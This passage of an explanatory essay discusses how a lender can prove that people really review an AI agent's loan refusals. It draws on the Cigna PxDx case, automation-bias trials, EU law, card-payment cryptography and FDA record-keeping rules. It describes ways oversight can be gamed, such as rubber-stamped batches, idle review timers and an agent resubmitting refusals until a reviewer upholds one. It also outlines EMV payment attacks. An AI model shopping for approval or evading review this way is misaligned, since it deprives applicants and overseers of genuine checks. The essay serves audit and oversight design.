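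Patients sued in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. The court therefore relied on the company's own records to decide whose claims had gone through PxDx. An applicant to the lender would have the same difficulty without an independent record.

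The judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits but let other plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed on 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. Both sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027 and had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar case was under way in Connecticut.

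### Work out the staff hours

The lender can do the same calculation for itself. It sent about 6,000 refusals in the first 20 days of April and sends about 9,000 in a full month. Suppose each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviews, after meetings, holidays and other work.

| Average time per review | Hours for 6,000 reviews | Hours for 9,000 reviews | Reviewers needed for a full month |
|---|---|---|---|
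| 1.2 seconds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 150 | 2 |
| 6 minutes | 600 | 900 | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 1,500 | 2,250 | 19 |

If the lender's three reviewers have 360 hours between them, or 2.4 minutes per refusal, they can't have given every refusal the six minutes that the lender says a proper review takes. An auditor can check this against the payroll, without relying on the review log.

Having enough staff doesn't prove that they spent the time reviewing. The review system can record when a reviewer opened and decided each application, but a reviewer may leave one open during lunch. If the lender disables the "uphold" button for the first 60 seconds, reviewers can read something else until it lights up. The log would then show that every review lasted at least a minute, enough to meet the threshold in Janssen's scheme.

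A short review can still be a good one. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that an applicant is under 18, but a dispute about self-employed income may take half an hour. The auditor should compare review times within each type of case and look for patterns that a careful reader couldn't produce, such as 40 decisions in a minute or identical review times all afternoon. The same written reason copied across hundreds of applications is another warning sign.

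The auditor should count the cases that each reviewer decided, because the average workload can be misleading. An average of 1,100 cases a month can include one reviewer who handles 4,000, and the lender could lower the average by giving review accounts to staff who rarely use them. Targets also matter, because a reviewer judged on speed has a reason not to find problems.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

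A reviewer with plenty of time may still accept a wrong decision because a machine made it, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

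When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right, the middle group 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%. The comparison doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done unaided, so some of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping them.

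Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors, all trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

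Neither experiment was about credit, and both involved far fewer cases than a reviewer at the lender would see. But the lender's queue may encourage automation bias even more. It contains only refusals, so every reviewer knows the agent's decision before opening the file.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that people may accept a recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. An interruption helps only if it makes them think rather than click again. The lender could ask reviewers to enter the applicant's income and debts from the original documents before they see the agent's figures. This takes longer, but it produces evidence that an auditor can compare with the documents.

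### Measure what reviewers catch

The most common measure of judgement is the override rate, the share of the agent's refusals that reviewers overturn. It depends on three things:

*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *o* is the override rate, *e* is the share of refusals that were wrong, *d* is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers overturn, and *f* is the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake.

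In the earlier example, reviewers uphold 99.8% of refusals, so the override rate *o* is 0.2%, or 18 of 9,000. We assume for now that they never overturn a correct refusal. If the agent is wrong in 0.2% of refusals, the reviewers catch every error. If it is wrong in 2%, the override rate is the same, but they catch only a tenth of the errors and 162 wrong refusals go out each month. The rate is also easy to manipulate, because a manager can tell reviewers to overturn a few dozen small-loan refusals a month whether or not the agent was wrong.

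**Planted errors** measure *d* directly. A tester adds made-up applications with wrong refusals to the queue, such as one in which the agent has misread an income of €42,000 as €4,200. If the reviewers catch 45 of 60, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. If they also correctly overturned 18 real refusals that month, there were probably about 24 wrong ones, of which they missed about six, or roughly three to eleven given the interval.

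This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A lender that wants a good score could plant obvious mistakes or tell the reviewers the day of the test, so the auditor should choose the errors, preferably by copying mistakes that past complaints revealed, and spread them through the month. With 60 planted cases and eight reviewers, each person gets only seven or eight, too few to compare individuals fairly. As with the test letters for the gate, the lender must leave these cases out of its real totals.

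In a **blind second review**, another credit officer decides a sample of real applications without seeing what the agent or the original reviewer decided. If the sample contains only refusals, the second reviewer can guess the agent's answer, so the lender needs to mix in applications that the agent approved. The lender must also remove the draft letter and any notes.

Suppose the sample includes 300 upheld refusals, and the second reviewer would have approved 12 of them. This 4% disagreement rate is not an error rate, because two careful officers can disagree about a borderline loan. A third person can examine the 12 cases. Even perfect agreement may be misleading if both officers trained under the same manager or read the same forged payslip. The auditor also has a reason to choose the second reviewers, because the lender could pick people who seldom disagree with their colleagues.

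Appeals provide some outside evidence. One patient in the ProPublica report appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it. A single case proves little about the rest, but it shows why a second opinion from inside the same company may not be enough. A small number of appeals is poor evidence of good reviews, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

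The auditor should look at all these measures together. A low override rate is reassuring if reviewers also catch most of the planted errors and blind reviewers rarely disagree with their decisions. An average of six minutes per case does not show that reviewers really reviewed the actions if they miss most of the planted errors.

### What EU law counts as human involvement

In Europe, whether the lender's refusals are legal may depend on these measures. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions, and the lender's defence is that a person decides every refusal. The GDPR doesn't specify how much that person must do.

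In guidelines last revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities ask for meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count. A signed grant would therefore prove only that the person approved the action, not that they were able to refuse it or used their judgement, which the guidelines also cover.

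The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related problem in the SCHUFA case, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. It withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

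The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get around Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the result therefore depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave.

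The judgment doesn't define meaningful human involvement, and it dealt with a score that passed from one company to another. But a regulator could apply the same reasoning to the lender's agent. If reviewers uphold 99.8% of the agent's refusals, then its refusal also almost always leads the lender to refuse. The lender would need to show that the agent is usually right and that reviewers overturn it when it isn't. It can show this with planted errors and blind reviews, but not with the override rate.

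The judgment may also affect the credit bureau that the agent queries. If the agent refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the bureau may be making an automated decision of its own, before any reviewer sees the file.

Article 22's restriction on fully automated decisions is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if no applicant complains. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that can't prove that a person reviewed its decisions might try to rely on one of these exceptions, but its position would be weak if it had told applicants that a person decides. The CJEU notes that automated decisions bring additional duties, including giving applicants meaningful information about the logic involved. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the lender must also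 let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

### Approve each action or a whole batch

Having a person approve each action gives the clearest record, but it can weaken the review. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They would focus people's attention on actions that are hard to reverse, uncertain, or likely to affect someone other than the user.

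Public documents rarely provide enough information to judge whether a person really reviewed an action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other public sources on AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, six clearly described where a person or policy could stop an action, and four described an independent check of the result. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Companies may also have controls they don't publish.

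Zhao recommends having a person approve a defined batch through the authorization server instead of confirming each action in the agent's interface. A batch grant can be as precise as individual grants. It might list 50 letters with their recipients and hashes, and the dispatch system would reject any added or edited letter.

Cigna's doctors reportedly signed 50 denials in ten seconds. A cryptographic signature over all 50 would have proved exactly which denials they approved, but not that they had read any of the claims. The lender therefore needs separate evidence for a batch, showing that the reviewer examined whatever the decision depends on.

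Reviewing routine messages may be a small task. If the agent wants to send 200 applicants the same request for a missing payslip, the reviewer can check the template, the rule for choosing recipients and a few examples. A mistake would cause some annoyance, and the lender could correct it the next day.

Refusals differ because each one depends on the applicant's circumstances. Version 4 of the lender's policy requires an officer to open every application and give a reason, so signing a batch unread would break it. An officer could read 20 applications, record a decision and a reason for each, and sign all 20 with one fingerprint. This would save 19 fingerprints but almost no reading time. If the lender has too few staff to read every refusal, it needs to hire more reviewers or stop claiming that a person reviews them all.

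## What payment systems teach

The lender needs evidence that a person reviewed each refusal before the letter went out. Banks need similar evidence for card payments. When a customer pays with a chip card, the bank that issued the card can check a code specific to that payment before approving it. Most chip cards follow EMV, a standard from the mid-1990s named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. *The EMV Standard* (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, 2020) reports that more than 80% of in-person card payments worldwide used EMV by December 2019.

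### One chip-card payment, step by step

Suppose a customer pays €80 in a shop, and the shop's terminal asks the card's issuer for approval. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) sets out the messages between card and terminal, and Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012), in *Chip and Skim*, describe what the issuer does with the result:

1. The terminal sends the card the amount, the currency, the date and a fresh number that nobody should be able to predict.
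2. The card adds one to its payment counter and computes a short code, the *cryptogram*, from the counter and the payment details.
3. The terminal forwards the details and the cryptogram to the issuer. It can't check the cryptogram itself because it doesn't have the key.
4. The issuer recomputes the cryptogram from the details it received and compares the two. It also rejects any counter value it has already seen, and checks the balance and whether anyone has reported the card stolen.
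5. The issuer sends back its decision with a cryptogram of its own, so the card can tell that the reply is genuine.
6. The card produces a final cryptogram that records the approval or refusal.

In simplified form, the card computes

*s* = f(*k*, *n*)

*A* = MAC(*s*, *m* ‖ *n*)

where *k* is a secret key that only the card and the issuer hold, *n* is the counter, *s* is a key for this payment alone, and *m* is the payment details. MAC stands for message authentication code, which resembles a digital signature except that the checker needs the same secret key as the maker. If somebody changes €80 to €800 on the way to the issuer, the recomputed cryptogram won't match. If somebody sends the same approved payment twice, the counter gives it away.

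The card can be stricter than the terminal but never more lenient. If the terminal requests the issuer's approval, the card may allow the request or decline the payment. If the card instead tries to approve the payment without the issuer, the terminal must end the transaction.

The lender's dispatch system works much the same way when it prints a letter only after checking a grant for it. But the lender owns that system, whereas the issuer is a separate company from the shop, has its own record of the counter, and may lose money if it approves a false payment.

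### What a genuine cryptogram can miss

A cryptogram protects only the data used to compute it. Basin and colleagues built a mathematical model of EMV and found that Visa's contactless protocol didn't protect the field that records how the shop verified the customer. They wrote a phone app that altered this field, so the terminal treated the customer as already verified on their own device. They then used their own cards to make payments above the PIN limit without a PIN, including one of about $190 in a shop. The cryptograms were genuine, and the bank accepted them.

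Basin and colleagues also used the model to find an attack on payments that a terminal approves offline. The thief supplies a false cryptogram, which the terminal can't check, and leaves with the goods. The issuer detects the fraud later, when the shop submits the payment. They didn't test this attack in shops because it would have defrauded the merchant.

Bond and colleagues found a different weakness when they examined the records of a disputed cash withdrawal in Majorca. The cash machine's "unpredictable" number was largely a counter that repeated every three minutes. A criminal with a tampered shop terminal could have collected cryptograms for future values of that number and used them at the machine later. The official test of terminals required only that four payments in a row have different numbers, so a simple counter would pass.

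A cryptogram also can't settle a dispute between a customer and the issuing bank, because the bank holds the same key and could have computed the cryptogram itself. The customer needs other records, which the bank also holds. Bond and colleagues report that banks often refused to hand over their logs and sometimes deleted them during a dispute. One customer, Alain Job, lost his case against his bank after it had destroyed the logs, although the judge warned that another court might be less tolerant. An applicant who disputes a lender's refusal would be in a similar position, which is a good reason for reviewers to sign with keys that the lender doesn't hold.

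### Tie the code to the amount and the payee

A payment card has no screen, so the customer relies on the terminal to display the amount it sends to the card. EU rules for remote payments, such as bank transfers on a phone, address this problem directly.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), *strong customer authentication* requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check produces a code that the bank may accept only once. For a remote payment, the bank must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank must protect both the payment message and what the customer sees on the screen.

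The lender's grants apply the same idea to a letter's hash. But the payment rules are looser in two ways that a lender shouldn't copy.

The code for a batch of payments need only cover the total and the list of payees. Suppose a company approves €900 for one supplier and €100 for another. If someone swapped the amounts, the total and the payees would stay the same, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid. The lender's batch grants avoid this by listing every letter's hash.

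The rules also don't require the code to come from a particular source. The European Banking Authority, which answers questions about them, has confirmed that the customer's device doesn't have to compute it. A bank can therefore comply by using a code from its own server, which is weaker evidence against the bank than a signature from the customer's phone.

Many payments need no such check at all. A bank may skip it for:

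- contactless payments of up to €50, within a limit of either €150 in total or five in a row since the last full check
- remote payments of up to €30, within a limit of either €100 or five in a row
- fares and parking fees at unattended machines
- payees whom the customer has already put on a trusted list
- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee
- remote payments that the bank's risk analysis rates as low-risk, if its fraud rate is low enough

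So a bank can claim that every payment had either a valid code or a listed exemption, which an auditor can test, but not that it authenticated every payment. A bank that uses the risk-analysis exemption must have its method and reported fraud rates audited every year, by an outside auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that. If the lender exempts some refusals from review, it should record the reason for each exemption and report how many of the exempted refusals were wrong.

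### Make the party with the weaker check pay

EMV, the chip card standard, required banks to replace their cards and shops to replace their terminals, and neither had much to gain unless the other did too. Card companies encouraged both with a *liability shift*, a change in who pays for fraud. In the US, since October 2015, they have generally charged the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops to the issuer or the shop's bank, whichever had not adopted the chip. The shop's bank usually passes this cost on, so shops with old terminals had to pay for fraud that issuers used to absorb.

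Basin and colleagues call the liability shift a strong incentive for banks to adopt EMV. But adoption didn't reduce fraud as much as EMV's supporters predicted. According to Bond and colleagues, criminals in the UK moved to internet and telephone payments, which EMV didn't cover, and copied chip cards onto magnetic strips that some cash machines still accepted. Counterfeit fraud rose after the UK finished introducing chip cards in 2005, and total fraud fell only after 2008. Bond and colleagues attribute the fall partly to better fraud detection and partly to tougher treatment of customers who disputed payments.

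The British version of the shift had a more serious flaw. Banks held the customer liable for a disputed payment if it involved a PIN, and the shop liable if it didn't. In the 2008/09 British Crime Survey, 44% of fraud victims said they didn't get all their money back. Customers couldn't improve the chip, fix a cash machine or inspect the logs, so charging them gave nobody a reason to strengthen the check. Basin and colleagues argue that their attacks undermine the case for the liability shift, because fraud can happen even when neither the customer nor the shop is careless.

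EU law now puts more of the burden on the bank. Under Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment. The bank's record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Under Article 74, a customer whose bank didn't require strong authentication bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

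A regulator could treat refusals the same way. It could presume that a refusal was not reviewed if the letter lacks a valid review record, and make the lender pay for reconsidering the refusal. The lender would then have a financial reason to protect the review log and would no longer benefit from losing it.

### Detect and record failures of the control

Cryptograms cover single payments. For the computer systems around those payments, card companies rely on the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. It applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4.0.1, described here, was still the published version in June 2026, when the council invited comments on it.

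PCI DSS is more specific about logs than the AI Act. Businesses must keep logs for at least 12 months, twice the Act's minimum, with the latest three months available immediately. They must copy logs promptly to a central server that is hard to alter, and use software that raises an alert if anyone changes an existing entry. Automated tools must review the most important logs every day. Clocks must agree across all systems, and staff must log and review any change to the time settings on critical systems.

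The most useful rule for the lender requires a business to promptly detect, report and fix any failure of a critical security control. The standard's examples include a firewall that goes offline or erases its own rules. The rule also covers the logging system and the tools that review the logs, so a missing log counts as a failure even if nothing else went wrong. It applied only to service providers until 31 March 2025, when it became mandatory for everyone covered by the standard.

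Here is how the rule would apply to the Sunday when the lender's review queue went down:

| What PCI DSS requires after a failure | What the lender would do and record |
|---|---|
| Restore the control | Restart the queue and confirm that it blocks an unreviewed test letter |
| Record how long the failure lasted | The date and time it started and ended |
| Find the cause and document the fix | The fault that let letters bypass the queue, and the change that corrected it |
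| Deal with problems that arose meanwhile | List the 60 letters, have officers review them, and correct any wrong refusals |
| Decide whether to do more | Whether to inform the regulator and the applicants |
| Stop it happening again | Make the dispatch system fail closed |
| Resume monitoring | Restart the hourly test letters and check the results |

These include the outage records an auditor needs to reach a verdict on the 60 letters. They would also show that the lender knew about the failure and acted on it, which a monthly total of reviews can't show.

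### Heartland passed its assessment

Businesses must also show that they follow PCI DSS. Visa's *PCI DSS Validation* requires merchants in its top tier to produce a report written by a qualified assessor, or by the merchant's own staff if a company officer signs it. Companies that process payments for others must prove their compliance to Visa every 12 months. If a company's documents expire, Visa marks the company yellow on a public register, then red, and removes it after 90 days.

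The best-known test of this system was the breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a US company that processed card payments for shops and restaurants. Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that criminals had planted software in its payment network, and prosecutors later said about 130 million card numbers were stolen. According to the indictment, the attack on Heartland's corporate network began in December 2007, about four months before the assessor approved the company.

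Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, blamed the assessors and called their audits worthless.

Both had a point. A company can meet the standard on the day of the assessment and break it a month later. But investigators who look for a lapse after a breach at a large company will usually find one, so breaches will rarely count against the standard or its assessors. Visa's *List of Compliant Service Providers* carried a disclaimer that a listing meant only that the company had passed on the basis of an assessor's report.

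The lender should expect the same dispute if it relies on a yearly certificate. Suppose an assessor approves the review queue in January and 60 letters bypass it in March. The certificate would not show whether the queue was already faulty in January or whether the assessor should have noticed. Hourly test letters could show when the fault began.

### Germany's signed cash registers

Like a dishonest lender, a shop that wants to evade tax must keep a record that looks complete but omits some entries. Older electronic tills made this easy because their owners could delete sales at the end of the day.

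Since 2020, section 146a of Germany's tax code has required most electronic tills to use a certified security module. When a cashier starts a sale, the module assigns it the next number and records the time. When the sale ends, the module signs the details. Deleting a sale later leaves a gap in the numbers, and changing one makes its signature invalid. The shop must also offer every customer a receipt with the sale's number, but the customer doesn't have to take it.

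But as with the gateway's receipts, a sale the cashier never enters leaves no gap. Under the original rules, a business could also avoid the module altogether by keeping its takings in an open cash drawer.

Tax inspectors therefore use evidence from outside the till to look for missing sales. They can arrive unannounced, watch the cashier and buy something themselves, then check whether their purchase appears in the shop's data. They can also compare sales with supplies. A pizzeria that bought 5,000 pizza boxes but recorded 3,000 takeaway pizzas may have left some sales out of its records. Similarly, the lender's auditor can submit test applications and check whether they appear in the lender's records, and can compare those records with the credit bureau's count of enquiries.

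Some evidence suggests that shops report more revenue when customers ask for receipts. The Brazilian state of São Paulo gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets for requesting receipts, and let them check online whether the shop had reported the sale and complain if it hadn't. The economist Joana Naritomi estimated that this raised the revenue shops reported by at least 21% over four years. Her estimate covers the rewards, online checks and complaints together, so it doesn't show what signed tills achieve by themselves.

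A lender could print the review number on each refusal letter. The applicant could then look up when the review took place, and report any letter that lacked a number. São Paulo's experience suggests that few people would check without a reward, but the lender couldn't predict which applicants would.

### When an AI agent does the shopping

An AI agent that buys things for a user breaks an assumption behind card payments, which is that a person approves each purchase at the moment of payment. Several companies have proposed ways to fill this gap. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses *mandates*, signed records of what the user has authorised, in three forms:

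- A *cart mandate* covers a purchase that the user approves in person. It lists the exact items and the price.
- An *intent mandate* covers a purchase that the agent makes later, while the user is away. It sets limits, such as a type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date.
- A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

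A cart mandate is close to the EU's rule for remote payments because the user signs for a known amount and seller. An intent mandate is weaker. Suppose a user authorises running shoes for up to €120, and the agent buys a pair for €115 in the wrong size from a shop that doesn't accept returns. The signature proves which limits the user set and that the purchase fell within the price limit, but not that the user wanted those shoes. On its face, an intent mandate alone wouldn't satisfy the EU rule, since the user signs before anyone knows the amount or the seller.

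Other schemes prove less about the user's wishes. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced in the same month, gives the agent a payment token that works with only one seller and only up to a set amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a shop check a signature that identifies the agent. The signature helps the shop tell a recognised shopping agent from a malicious program, but it doesn't show what the user approved.

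### Which AI decisions are like payments

Three conditions make it easier to prove that a check ran on a payment. Somebody outside the company loses money if the check is missing and can notice that it is. Everyone uses the same message format, so an issuer can check cards used in millions of shops. And it is clear what to check, because a payment has one amount, one payee and one moment of approval.

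| AI action | Does an outsider lose out, and can they tell? | Is there a standard message? | Is it clear what counts as one action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Yes, the issuer checks before approving | Yes | Yes, one payment |
| Refusal of a loan | The applicant loses, but can't see whether anyone reviewed it | No | Mostly, one letter |
| Ranking of job applicants | Those at the bottom lose, but may not know about the ranking | No | Not entirely, since each position depends on the others |
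| Advice in a long conversation | The user may lose, but may not recognise bad advice | No | No, it could be a sentence or the whole conversation |
| Change to an internal customer record | The customer may lose, but seldom sees the record | No | Partly, since one decision may involve many changes |

Refusal letters are the most similar to payments, and the lender can supply part of what they lack by giving each letter a review number that the applicant can check. A presumption against unreviewed letters gives the lender a reason to keep good records. If regulators agreed on one format for review records, they could also use the same software to check every lender.

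The other actions are harder. An employer could treat each ranking as one action and have a person approve the whole list, but the candidates at the bottom would still have no way to detect a skipped review. For advice, the employer or lender would first have to decide what a reviewer is approving. If a policy requires review of "financial advice", they can't get a reliable count until they decide whether a chat with ten suggestions contains one piece of advice or ten.

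## What medical device regulation teaches

Unlike a bank, which can check each card payment before approving it, a company that makes sterile syringes can't check each syringe, because opening the packet to look for bacteria ruins the product. Regulators of drugs and medical devices therefore rely on records made during production, proof that the process works, and users' reports of harm. The lender has a similar problem checking its reviewers' judgement, because nobody knows the right decision in most of the cases where they uphold a refusal.

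### Duties in the factory and in the hospital

On 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its quality-system rule for medical device manufacturers with the international standard ISO 13485. FDA inspectors can now read a manufacturer's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule largely exempted from inspection.

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, shows how US rules divide the work:

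| Who | When | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | While making the pump | Run a quality system, validate processes and keep production records |
| Manufacturer | Once the pump is in use | Investigate complaints, and report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to FDA, normally within 30 days |
| Hospital | Once the pump is in use | Report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days |

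None of these duties requires the hospital to prove that a nurse checked the pump's settings before every infusion. The lender is in the hospital's position, because it uses a product and has promised a check on each use. The lender can learn more from how manufacturers document production.

### Electronic records and signatures

eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), better known as 21 CFR Part 11, sets out when FDA will treat electronic records as equivalent to paper. It applies to records that other FDA rules require. Its main requirements are:

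- The system automatically records the time of every entry, change and deletion in an *audit trail*. A change must not hide the earlier entry.
- The company keeps the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.
- The software checks that each person has authority for what they are doing and, where appropriate, enforces the order of the steps.
- Each signature shows the signer's name, the time and its meaning, such as review or approval.
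- Nobody can use ordinary means to move a signature from one record to another.
- The company validates the system, including its ability to detect invalid or altered records.

The meaning of a signature matters because it shows whether the named person decided the case or merely passed it on. The lender's log would be inadequate because its single status, "reviewed", doesn't distinguish between the two.

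Part 11 also requires a signature that does not rely on biometrics to have at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Someone signing many records in one continuous session enters all the components for the first record and can then use just one, as long as only that person can use it. A credit officer could therefore sign 20 refusals separately with little extra effort, and each would have its own signing time.

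The company must set up its passwords so that nobody can use another person's signature without someone else's help. This stops a clerk acting alone, but not a manager who tells a reviewer to hand over a password.

The rule is also weaker against the company as a whole. Part 11 calls a system *closed* if the people responsible for the records also control access to it, and it requires no outside witness for such a system. It mentions encryption and digital signature standards only as extra measures for systems whose access someone else controls. An FDA inspector can examine a closed system, but an administrator may already have switched off its audit trail.

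According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide from a technology company, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of Part 11's provisions on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. The underlying rules on drugs and devices still apply in full.

### Keep the failed tests

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what the agency expects of drug manufacturers' records under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the minimum standard for making drugs. The guidance isn't itself binding, but much of it describes binding regulations. It defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, so an incomplete record lacks integrity even if nobody has changed it.

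The guidance is especially useful on how to handle failed results. When a batch of tablets fails a test, a chemist could keep testing samples until one passed and report only that result. FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. Some laboratories hid the practice by labeling tests of real samples as trial runs of the instrument. A manufacturer may set a failed result aside only with a documented scientific reason, and both the result and the investigation stay in the batch record.

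The lender's agent could do the same thing with human reviewers, resubmitting an overturned refusal to one after another until someone upheld it. The lender should therefore keep a record of every review of an application, including abandoned reviews, and require a written reason before a later decision replaces an earlier one.

Saving only the final result would defeat this rule, so FDA expects laboratories to save data after each step. Its example is a chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its components and measures them. The laboratory should save the data from each injection as soon as it ends, including aborted ones, instead of saving the whole set at the end.

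Several of the agency's other points would also improve the lender's records:

- **Independent administrators.** The people who can alter files and settings shouldn't be responsible for the content of the records. At the lender, the head of the review team shouldn't administer the review log.
- **No shared accounts.** If three reviewers use one login, nobody can attribute a decision to one of them. A shared account is acceptable only for viewing.
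- **Numbered forms.** A manufacturer can issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every one afterwards, including spoiled forms. As with the numbers on the lender's letters, work done without a form leaves no gap.
- **Usable copies.** A printout can omit information that was in the original file. If the lender gives the regulator a PDF of its log, the regulator may lose the history of changes.

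FDA also requires staff to review a record's audit trail along with the record. When the rules require them to review data before a batch is released, they must review the audit trail by then too. If the lender did this, an officer would check changes to the review log before the letters went out, while a bad letter could still be stopped. The officer could perhaps work from an automatic list of reviews that somebody had edited or backdated.

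### How inspectors found the missing results

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, shows what happens when nobody reads the audit trail. In 2005 FDA inspectors compared its electronic test data with its reported results and found that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones, for instance by substituting samples or changing recorded weights. The inspectors noted that the company's quality unit had not reviewed the electronic data and audit trails before releasing batches. Able recalled all its products and went bankrupt, and several former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

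The audit trail was useful at Able because staff had done the tests on a system that recorded them. In late 2022, inspectors at a plant of the Indian company Intas Pharmaceuticals relied on discarded documents instead. They found a truck loaded with plastic bags of shredded documents, and learned that an analyst had poured acid on a bin containing torn printouts from laboratory scales. A secure log would not have revealed these documents if their contents had never been entered in it.

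Other cases start with a report from an employee. Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the drug maker Ranbaxy, told FDA about falsified data there. In 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the agency about when it had carried out tests. FDA's guidance says a company must formally investigate any suspected falsification, however it learns of it. The lender should give reviewers a way to report pressure or borrowed passwords to someone outside their own management.

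An inspector can also look beyond the records a rule requires. According to the guidance, FDA routinely asks for other records that help reconstruct what happened, such as shipping records, and an email authorising the release of a batch counts as a production record. The regulator could likewise ask the lender for managers' messages about the review queue on the Sunday it was down.

### Prove the process before relying on it

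Complete records don't show that a syringe is sterile, so ISO 13485 also requires *process validation*. If a manufacturer can't or doesn't check the output of a process, so that defects would appear only in use, it must first show that the process consistently gives the planned result. To validate a steriliser, the manufacturer might place packets of hardy bacteria in the spots hardest to heat, run the cycle several times and confirm that no bacteria survive. It then fixes the temperature and time, monitors them in every load, and validates the process again if it changes something important.

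Human review at the lender is also a process whose output nobody can fully check. The lender could validate it before launch with planted errors, after writing down the detection rate it needs. If the reviewers catch a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* planted ones is *pⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *p*₀, when they miss none, the lender needs enough cases that

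*p*₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Detection rate to show | Planted errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the reviewers miss one error, the lender needs 46 cases to show a rate of 90%. The reviewers in the earlier example, who caught 45 of 60, would fail. The lender would then have to give them more time, better information or a different task before it launched the agent.

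The test must match the intended use. In FDA's example, a drug maker that has shown its production software works as specified must also check that a particular set of production instructions in that software contains the right calculations. At the lender, testing the review software in general wouldn't reveal that the screen for joint applications leaves out the second person's income.

Validation gives less assurance about people than about sterilisers. Heat will kill the same bacteria in the same way next month, but reviewers may work more carefully during a test and lose concentration after 3,000 real cases. If the agent gets a new model, it may also make subtler errors than those the reviewers learned to catch, so the lender should repeat the validation before switching models. The errors planted during normal work matter more than the launch test because they show how reviewers usually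 perform.

A manufacturer with a validated steriliser must still record each load, because a load that never went through the cycle isn't sterile. Likewise, the lender can't use a high detection rate in tests to excuse its 60 unreviewed letters.

### What an infusion pump's log can settle

Many infusion pumps keep an event log of the settings staff entered, the doses delivered and any alarms. When a patient is harmed, the log can help investigators distinguish a faulty pump from a mistaken setting.

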